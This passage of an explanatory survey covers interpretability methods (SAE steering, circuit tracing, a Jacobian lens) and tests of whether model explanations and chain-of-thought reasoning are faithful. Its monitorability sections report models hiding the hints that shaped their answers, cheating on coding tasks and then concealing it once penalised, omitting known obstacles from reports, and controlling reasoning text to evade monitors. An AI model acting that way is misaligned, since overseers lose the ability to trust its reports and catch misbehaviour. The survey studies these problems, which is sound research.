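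Changing a feature tests whether it has the effect its label suggests. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set one feature to a chosen value α, rebuild the layer's activity and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The result is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (\alpha - h_j)\,d_j$$

where h_j is the feature's original activity and d_j is its direction in the layer. If raising a "baseball" feature makes the model put baseball into an unrelated poem, the label is probably right. This shows that the feature can change the output, but not that it contributed to any particular answer the model gave by itself. Testing that requires switching the feature off for the prompt in question.

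### Comparisons with simpler methods

Developers usually judge sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how accurately they reconstruct a model's activity with a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs on eight measures to find out whether this accuracy predicts how useful an SAE is. One measure tests whether changing features can make a model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the local language. Another tests whether removing a few features corrects a classifier that has learned to use gender when predicting people's professions.

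SAEs that reconstructed well did not reliably do well on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, reconstructed slightly worse than some other designs but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Larger SAEs reconstructed better and had higher label scores, but in most designs they also had more feature absorption. The team acknowledges that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks.

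*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. In the detection test, a method had to pick out texts that contained the concept. In the steering test, it had to make the model include the concept while following an unrelated instruction. A language model graded the output from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero.

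| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
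| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples instead of by its name raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAE often had a suitable feature that searching by label missed. Counting words did almost as well, so the texts can't have been very hard to tell apart. The linear classifier detected concepts almost as well as any method, but pushing the model's activity along the same direction hardly steered it, which shows that a concept can be present in the model's activity along a direction the model hardly uses.

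Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to automatic labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen tried better labels, matching features to the topic tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts. Their features steered nearly as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. But they first filtered out features that seemed unlikely to steer well, then kept only the best matches. Their result shows that some SAE features are good for steering, but it doesn't help a user whose concept of interest has no such feature.

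### Linking features into a circuit

*Circuit tracing* connects a model's active features into a graph for one output, because a list of those features doesn't show how the model got from the question to the answer. Researchers run the model on a prompt, record the active features, and hold the attention weights fixed so that more of the calculation becomes linear. They then measure how much each feature contributes to later ones. If a feature has an activity of 4 and a later feature rises by 0.5 for each unit, the first contributes 2 to the second. Researchers remove the weak links to make the graph small enough to read.

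In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a graph of internal features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from Dallas features to Texas features, and from there to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which supports both the "Texas" label and the link from those features to the answer. They got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If a feature is labeled wrongly, the graph contains the same error. The method also holds the attention weights fixed, so the graphs don't explain why the model moved information from one word to another.

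### Words a model is ready to produce

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid the separate labelling step by reading a model's activity directly as words. Their *Jacobian lens* uses the matrix of gradients between a layer and the final layer:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

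Here h is the activity at a layer, ℓ is the layer under study, t is a word's position and t′ is the same or a later position. The average covers 1,000 prompts, so it describes what a pattern of activity usually leads the model to output, now or later. Multiplying the current activity by J and applying the model's normal output step gives a ranked list of words.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. A successful swap is evidence that the concept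 was present, that the word fitted it and that the answer depended on it.

The team also found the hidden concepts by a separate method and split each one into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The lens part usually accounted for 10–15% of the concept's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28%, and on 6% when the team held the lens part fixed. So the lens part seems to matter most for this kind of reasoning.

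The lens lists only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and it doesn't show how the listed concepts relate. Models trained to describe a model's internal activity in full sentences can express such relations but may also make things up. Some of the lens's lists make no sense to the researchers, especially in the first third of the layers. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, though *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. The paper's title refers to a theory of human consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences.

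In some cases, a correctly named concept made no difference to the output. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's example of a famous author in the passage's language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. Results were similar across eight passages.

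The lens also missed information the model was using. When the model continued a text whose lines had a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, so it must have been tracking their length. Yet almost no numbers appeared in the lens unless the question required a count. So if ethnicity never appeared in the lens while a model assessed loan applications, an auditor couldn't conclude that the model was ignoring it.

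## Explanations in words and what language models say about themselves

A sentence can express relations that a heat map or a list of active concepts can't, such as "the applicant has a job, but the bank also requires a home". It is also easy to write without any information about the decision. A language model trained on thousands of refusal letters can write a convincing letter for applicant A without access to the model that refused the loan.

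Suppose A's refusal comes with the sentence "You do not own a home." Four different processes could have produced it.

A separate model may write the explanation in words, which researchers then usually call a *rationale*. In 2016, Hendricks and colleagues trained a network to write sentences justifying a bird classifier's labels. The network learned from people's descriptions of bird photographs, so it learned what people mention about a species, which may not be what the classifier used. Similarly, an explainer trained on a bank's old letters would give a loan applicant the reason that loan officers usually gave.

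The model that made the decision may instead have written the explanation afterwards, when someone asked it why. It is then continuing a conversation that already contains its answer. Some of its internal activity from making the decision is still available to it, but ordinary training mostly rewards explanations that people find convincing. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. But their circuit tracing showed that one path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit.

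The sentence may also come from *reasoning text*, often called a chain of thought, which a model writes before it answers. Developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct final answers. There is more reason to think reasoning text is faithful, because the model takes each word as input when it produces the next, so the text can affect the answer. But other influences can affect the answer without passing through the text.

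Finally, a model trained to describe internal activity may have produced the sentence from a record of the decision model's activations. It has the right evidence, but it is still a language model producing likely text, so it can fill gaps with guesses.

### Adding a hint and checking whether the text mentions it

Most later work builds on a test that Turpin and colleagues published in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a bias built in. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. These biases cut accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, yet of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

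Those models predate the long reasoning that developers now train for. In 2025, Anthropic repeated the test on two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length did not indicate greater candour. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

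Young then tested 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. The score is

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

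Across all 12 models, the rate was 69.7% (7,161 of 10,276). It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size accounted for almost none of the variation.

This doesn't show that models have become more open since 2025. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge also matters a great deal. Young scored the same answers in two ways, once with Claude Sonnet 4 and once with keyword matching backed up by a panel of three other language models:

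| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the highest disclosure rate by the method with the keyword stage and the second lowest by Sonnet's classification. The keyword stage counts any mention of the professor's opinion, while Sonnet had to classify whether the reasoning depended on it. Much of the reasoning probably mentions the professor and then argues independently for the same answer.

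Each model also answered each version of a question only once. An answer that changed to the hinted option for an unrelated reason would therefore count as influenced by the hint, and the influence would probably count as undisclosed.

Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher count based only on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts included an acknowledgment of the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. If a bank showed applicants only the final answer, they would miss most of these acknowledgments.

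Some reasoning models also write that they saw no hint in a question when they used one to answer it, according to an earlier study described in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026). How often a model acknowledges hints also depends on the kind of hint. In another study that Young cites, on 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Changing the reasoning and watching the answer

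A hint test can show that a model's written reasoning left something out, but not whether the reasoning affected the answer. To test that, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, then had the models answer from the altered version. If the answer stays the same after most of the reasoning is removed, it probably didn't depend on that reasoning. The results varied a lot between tasks, so a model's reasoning can matter for an algebra problem but have little effect on the answer to an easy science question.

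Tutek and colleagues (2025) change the model rather than the text of its reasoning. They train it to unlearn the content of one reasoning step, then check whether its answer changes. Other researchers look for the answer inside the network while the model is still writing. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of this kind, which found models that had settled on an answer early but kept producing reasoning.

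Text that passes these tests can still omit a cause. In Arcuschin and colleagues' experiment, the model called the income on the janitor's loan application suspicious for one ethnicity and a strength for another. If a researcher deleted the remark about suspicious income and the model then approved the loan, the remark would have been a real cause of the rejection. But ethnicity would have been a cause of the remark, and no edit to the model's text would reveal that.

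### Testing what the explanation implies

If a language model gives A's lack of a home as the decisive factor, this can be checked by adding a home to the application and submitting it again. The check needs a new conversation, since otherwise the model can simply stay consistent with its earlier answer. Madsen and colleagues (2024) ran checks of this kind in *Are Self-Explanations from Large Language Models Faithful?* They prompted each model to edit a text so that its own classification of the text would change, then had it classify the edited text in a new conversation. Whether the edit changed the classification depended on the model and the task, and so did which style of explanation was most faithful.

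Mayne and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that models could usually describe a change to the input that would flip their decision, but the change was much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models often suggested one too small to work. A borrower who followed such explanations could save for much longer than necessary or be refused again.

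As with any counterfactual, passing this test doesn't rule out other influences, such as ethnicity.

A broader test is whether a reader can use the explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this *counterfactual simulatability*. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanation's *precision* is the share of such predictions that match the model's actual answers. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision was low and did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. Training a model on people's approval could therefore make its explanations more convincing without making them more accurate.

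The loan model shows what the measure rewards. A reader told only "A was refused for not owning a home" might conclude that homeowners get loans. That rule is right for five of the other seven possible applicants and wrong for the two homeowners without jobs. Guessing "refused" for everyone would also be right five times out of seven, so by this measure the sentence is worth nothing, although it is true. "The bank approves people who have both a job and a home" predicts all seven. (Other researchers run this kind of test with human subjects and with many sorts of explanation.)

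### GPT-6 Astra and the decline in monitorability

Developers increasingly use reasoning text to watch for misbehaviour, so they care about *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can tell from the available evidence what a model did and why. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model's reasoning is substantially less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

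In the standard tests, Astra performed a task without being told to hide anything, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as the monitor by answering a question about what Astra had done. The monitor was given only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final output, or all of these. In some tests OpenAI changed the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor had to detect whether the change had influenced Astra's answer. In others it had to identify which steps Astra took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether Astra had exploited a flaw in a coding task.

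The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning text. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra writing less, and more often writing nothing or almost nothing, which left the monitor with less evidence. The gap narrowed when the two models' reasoning was equally long, but it remained in two sets of tests. In those tests, the added information changed Astra's answers while its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that information. Turpin and colleagues had found the same pattern three years earlier in much weaker models.

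However, a monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers were more likely to cite the added information. In one set of health questions, Astra's reasoning tended to leave out this same information. A monitor that saw everything still did worse with Astra at most lengths.

Astra can also follow instructions about how to write its reasoning text. OpenAI measures this with questions that come with rules such as "use only lowercase letters". In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated low scores on this test as reassuring, since a model that can't control its reasoning text would struggle to disguise it. Six months later, Astra followed the rule in 60.9% of reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for an older model, GPT-5.5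 Thinking. In one example, Astra was given a history question and told to think about something else. Its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, and its answer was correct.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cautions that its findings come largely from tests that told Astra to evade monitoring. That fairly describes the evasion results, but the standard scores fell without any such instruction. The trend has continued with the next version, which OpenAI released in November with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

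### How much a model has to write down

The best argument for relying on reasoning text as an explanation is that models need it for hard problems. A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each word, so it has to write down intermediate results and read them back during a long calculation. Korbak and colleagues made this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). If they are right, a model can leave its reasoning out of the text on easy tasks but not on hard ones.

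There is good evidence for this. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI used GPT-4o to read a stronger model's reasoning during training. The stronger model wrote things like "Let's hack" before cheating on programming tasks, and GPT-4o detected the cheating more reliably from the reasoning than from the actions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide its working for a hard problem inside unrelated text. The history question is also consistent with this, since Astra could recall one name without any working and write about a desk instead.

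A bias can affect a language model's answer without any intermediate steps for the model to write down. For example, an applicant's ethnicity can directly lead the model to treat their income as suspicious. Reasoning text is therefore probably most informative about long plans and least informative about the simple influences that a refused borrower would want to challenge.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A text may accurately describe the steps that led to an answer but leave out what prompted them, which makes it incomplete but not false. This is a reasonable defence of the text as a record of steps, so disclosure rates shouldn't be treated as a complete measure of faithfulness. However, an auditor looking for discrimination still needs to know the cause that the text leaves out.

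Models also need to write out less of their reasoning than before. With its reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may have become about ten times longer. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better pretraining and some changes of architecture improve models' ability to work without written reasoning. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over their reasoning text. They call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expect monitorability to fall as models become more capable.

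Astra uses one such architecture, a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times, letting it compute more before it writes a word. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning steps were completely opaque. OpenAI does not yet know why Astra gained greater control over its reasoning text during reinforcement learning, but it is quite confident that the architecture was not the cause.

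### Training models to explain themselves accurately

Punishing bad reasoning, the most direct approach, failed to stop the cheating in OpenAI's 2025 study. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI penalised the model for writing about cheating, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so the monitor detected less of the cheating.

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Turpin and colleagues first trained a model on examples that acknowledged the influence of hints, then put it through reinforcement learning that rewarded exploiting them. Afterwards, the model mentioned the hints' influence 94% of the time, and only 6% of its answers were undetected exploits, compared with 88% without the first stage. The researchers had planted the hints themselves, so the result doesn't show that the model would disclose an influence nobody had planted.

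OpenAI has tested separate *confessions*, in which a model answers and then reports whether it broke any instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, so the model is not penalized for admitting a violation. A confession covers what the model did, but not necessarily why. Ordinary reports have not clearly improved. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

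To check whether a model correctly explains its choices, researchers need to know what caused them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between options such as flats or loans using randomly generated weights for each attribute. The prompts never stated these weights. The researchers estimated them from the models' choices and compared the estimates with the weights the models reported. The reports were fairly accurate, and further training on accurate reports improved them, even for preferences the researchers had not instilled. A bank could run the same check by varying one feature of an application at a time. But the method assumes that each attribute has its own weight, so it would miss an effect that depends on having both a job and a home.

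*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers for training. One such experiment replaces part of a model's internal activity and records what happens to the output. Models trained on tens of thousands of these results could predict the results of new experiments to some extent. A model usually explained itself better than a different model could explain it, even when the other model was more capable, which suggests that it was using some access to its own workings. Any mistake in the experiments would carry over into the explanations.

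Descriptions that one model gives of another model's activations are also hard to check. Researchers insert the recorded activations into the describing model as if they were words and train it to answer questions about them. But if the original prompt was about Paris, a description that mentions France may come more from the describing model's own knowledge than from the activations. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that models could pass several of the usual tests without access to the activations. Karvonen and colleagues use a harder test in *Activation Oracles* (2025). They fine-tune a model to hold information that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as facts about an invented person, and check whether the describing model can recover it. The describing model often could, although it had never trained on activations from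 a fine-tuned model.

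## Testing explanations against the model

Nobody can check an explanation of a large model against the true reasons for its output, because nobody knows them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who knew which features were important to the model would not need to estimate their importance. Every automatic test therefore measures something else, such as how far the model's score falls when the tester hides the features with the highest attributions.

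Some developers rely on proofs that a method has desirable properties such as completeness. Wang and colleagues warn that such properties may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful or useful. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that completeness and linearity guarantee little.

### Removing what the explanation picked out

A *deletion curve* tests the order in which an explanation ranks the features. The tester removes the top-ranked feature, then the next, and records the score each time. If the ranking is right, the score should fall early. Samek and colleagues (2017) summarise the curve by its average drop, which they call the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

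$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[s(x)-s(x_k)\big]$$

Here s is the score, x_k is the input without its k top-ranked features, and L is the number of removals. An *insertion curve* instead starts from a blurred image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so the score should rise early.

The loan applicant with a job, a home and no default scores 0.8. Removing the job and then the home lowers the score to 0.3 and then 0.2, an average drop of about 0.37 with L = 2. Removing the home first lowers it to 0.4 and then 0.2, an average drop of about 0.33. An explanation that ranks the job above the home therefore does better on this test. Only the ranking affects the result, so attributions of 0.35 and 0.25 do as well as 10 and 1.

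For text, an explanation is often just a set of words, R, that supposedly led to the output. DeYoung and colleagues defined two tests for such sets in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models:

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x)-s(\text{only } R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x)-s(x \text{ without } R)$$

A good explanation should score low on sufficiency, because the chosen words should be enough to produce the output, and high on comprehensiveness, because the output should change greatly without them.

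*ERASER* also includes words that people marked as supporting each answer. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that these words don't necessarily have good sufficiency or comprehensiveness, so they can't be assumed to be the correct explanations of a model's answers. You would expect this if the model doesn't process text the way people do. Comparing an explanation with the words people marked tests its plausibility, and a faithful explanation should fail this test if the model relies on strange words.

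*Infidelity*, from Yeh and colleagues (2019), tests the size of the attributions. The tester changes the input by a random amount I, uses the attributions φ to predict the change in the score, and averages the squared error:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The result depends on which changes the tester makes. For the same applicant, occlusion assigns 0.5 to the job and 0.4 to the home, while the Shapley values are 0.35 and 0.25. If the tester removes only one feature at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.0225. If the tester also removes both features together and weights all three removals equally, the Shapley values score better, with an infidelity of 0.015 compared with 0.03 for occlusion.

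### Unnatural inputs and retraining

All these tests run the model on damaged inputs. If the score falls, the tester may have removed something important, or the model may perform poorly on images full of grey dots.

Hooker and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs therefore remained, and most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar inputs.

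Their benchmark, *RemOve And Retrain* (ROAR), builds in this retraining:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the damaged training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the damaged test images. A larger fall means a better explanation.

They checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained it, accuracy didn't fall until they started removing the useful features.

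On three large image datasets, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients) did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Two related methods, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

Another problem with retraining is that it tests a different network from the one the explanation described. On the loan form, for example, property tax always matches home ownership. If an explanation correctly ranks home ownership first, ROAR removes that column, and the new model learns to use property tax instead. Accuracy stays the same, so the correct explanation looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and test several levels of removal, hoping to see a sudden fall in accuracy once all copies of the information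 are gone.

The shape of a saliency map also affects its ROAR score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing half of each bird photograph without using a model. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered and 28% accurate when they formed a single random rectangle. The rectangle is therefore a much better explanation by ROAR's standard, even though neither pattern contains any information about a network.

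They then blurred the saliency maps from real methods. Blurring a map without using the model can't add information about the model, but it causes the test to remove connected areas of the image. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on a later variant called ROAD. This makes Hooker and colleagues' comparison with random pixels harder to interpret, since a method could beat scattered pixels partly by removing connected ones.

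Developers can also cheat on removal tests. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that detects whether an input is a full text, only the chosen words, or the text without them. The wrapper doesn't change the model's answers to full texts, but it changes the output on the other two. On a dataset about clinical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.13 to 0.61, while the model's accuracy score stayed at 58.2. The comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65. Slack and colleagues fooled LIME in much the same way, by detecting the artificial applicants it generates.

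### Randomising the model

A weaker requirement is that an explanation should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network can't have learned any real connection between images and labels, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

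Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes back through a network's ReLUs, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps hardly changed in the weight test, even when no learned weights were left. The maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

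Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input had mixed results. After the weights were randomized, a person could still make out the bird in the map, although the signs of the attributions no longer matched the originals. Both methods multiply by the input, so part of the image appears in the map regardless of what the network has learned. Someone checking these maps by eye could easily mistake a randomized network for a trained one.

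Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task could explain the failures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A trained network's saliency map should highlight the digit, and an untrained network's map may well do so too because there is nothing else to respond to. Matching maps therefore don't necessarily mean that the method is at fault.

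They built tasks in which the correct saliency map for a trained network would differ from an untrained network's map. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a particular group of classes. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this test. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the untrained network but only the relevant one for the trained network.

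So guided backpropagation does use the model at least some of the time. But Adebayo and colleagues' result still matters for ordinary photographs, where the method may produce the same map for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that, on a suitable task, the test may be too easy to separate good methods from mediocre ones, which seems more important to me when choosing a method.

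The result of the weight test also depends on the network's design. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) ran the test on three networks that locate objects in photographs and scored the maps on six visual criteria. All four methods scored 7 on the detector EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on an older one, SSD. The methods differed only on Faster R-CNN, where the two based on Integrated Gradients scored 5 and the two based on guided backpropagation scored 1. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation discards nothing there and reduces to plain gradients. The scores come from people inspecting 15 detections, so small differences mean little.

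### Planting the answer

When testers don't know the correct explanation, they can build a case in which they do. Hooker and colleagues did this with their 16 features, Yona and Greenfeld with paired photographs, and Kim and colleagues with captions printed on photographs to test TCAV. CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark from 2020, uses computer-generated scenes and questions about particular objects, so a good saliency map should highlight those objects.

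A weakness of this test is that the tester controls the data but not what the network learns from it. Yona and Greenfeld argue that a network can be accurate on their tasks only by attending to the right object. But their paired-photograph network was right about 77% of the time, so it may have relied on the wrong photograph in some of the other cases. A map that highlighted the wrong photograph in those cases would correctly show what the network used.

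Using a model with a readable formula avoids this. OpenXAI, a toolkit that Agarwal and colleagues released in 2022, compares explanations of logistic regression with the model's own coefficients. The tester still has to decide what a correct attribution is. In the scoring system that gives one point for a job and one for a home, the coefficients are 1 and 1, but applicant A's Shapley values with a zero baseline are 1 and 0, because A has no home. A test against the coefficients would mark the Shapley values wrong, although they correctly divide up the one point that A scored.

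Planted answers are also usually simple. A method that finds four useful features out of 16 may still fail on a network that combines thousands of weak clues.

### Stability tests and toolkits

Stability tests measure how much an explanation changes when the input barely does. Yeh and colleagues' *max sensitivity* is the largest change within a small distance r of the input:

$$\text{max sensitivity} = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}\lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\rVert$$

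Average sensitivity uses the mean change instead. Pereira and colleagues estimated both from 20 slightly altered copies of each record. Lower figures are better, but a method that gives everyone the same explanation scores zero, the best possible result. A faithful explanation also has to change where the model's output changes. If a lender's rule changes abruptly at an income of £30,000, applicants earning £29,900 and £30,100 may need very different explanations.

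*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) adapts a software-testing method that checks whether outputs relate to one another as they should when the correct output is unknown. One check compares equally accurate models. If two of them have the same most important feature, changing it should move both predictions in the same direction. Another check, the *explanation fragility index*, is the share of supposedly unimportant features that noticeably alter the prediction or the explanation when changed. For applicant A with a zero baseline, the Shapley values of home ownership and default are both 0. Adding a home raises the score by 0.4 and adding a default lowers it by 0.2, so the index is 100%, the worst possible value.

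Software now makes it easy to run many tests at once. Pereira and colleagues count 27 in the Quantus toolkit: nine for faithfulness, four for stability, six for localisation, three for complexity, three for mathematical properties and two that randomise the model. Captum, a popular library for producing explanations, has two tests. Many of the tests were designed for images. To use one of them on tables, Pereira and colleagues had to reshape each row of data so that Quantus would treat its features as pixels.

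Only some of the 27 tests check whether an explanation is true. Complexity tests measure how widely an explanation spreads credit across the input features, but an explanation that credits only a few features can still be wrong. Localisation tests check whether a saliency map highlights the region that the tester considers relevant. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful saliency map would highlight the snow, so it would fail a localisation test if the tester had marked the animal as the relevant region.

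### When the tests disagree

Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to anyone with a guarantor or a deposit and 0 to everyone else. An applicant has both, but the explanation of their score lists only the guarantor. Keeping only the guarantor leaves the score at 1, so sufficiency is 0, its best value. Removing the guarantor also leaves the score at 1, because the deposit remains, so comprehensiveness is 0, its worst value.

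If the model required both, keeping only the guarantor would lower the score to 0, so sufficiency would be 1, its worst value. Removing the guarantor would also lower the score to 0, so comprehensiveness would be 1, its best value.

Both results are correct. In the original model, a guarantor is enough for approval but not necessary, and "because you have a guarantor" could mean that the guarantor was enough or that it was necessary. Listing both the guarantor and the deposit would score best on both tests, but might lead the applicant to think that both were required.

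Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which three tests each prefer a different explanation. The model has four features and gives the input a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, each explanation counts as its two top-ranked features:

| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
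|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

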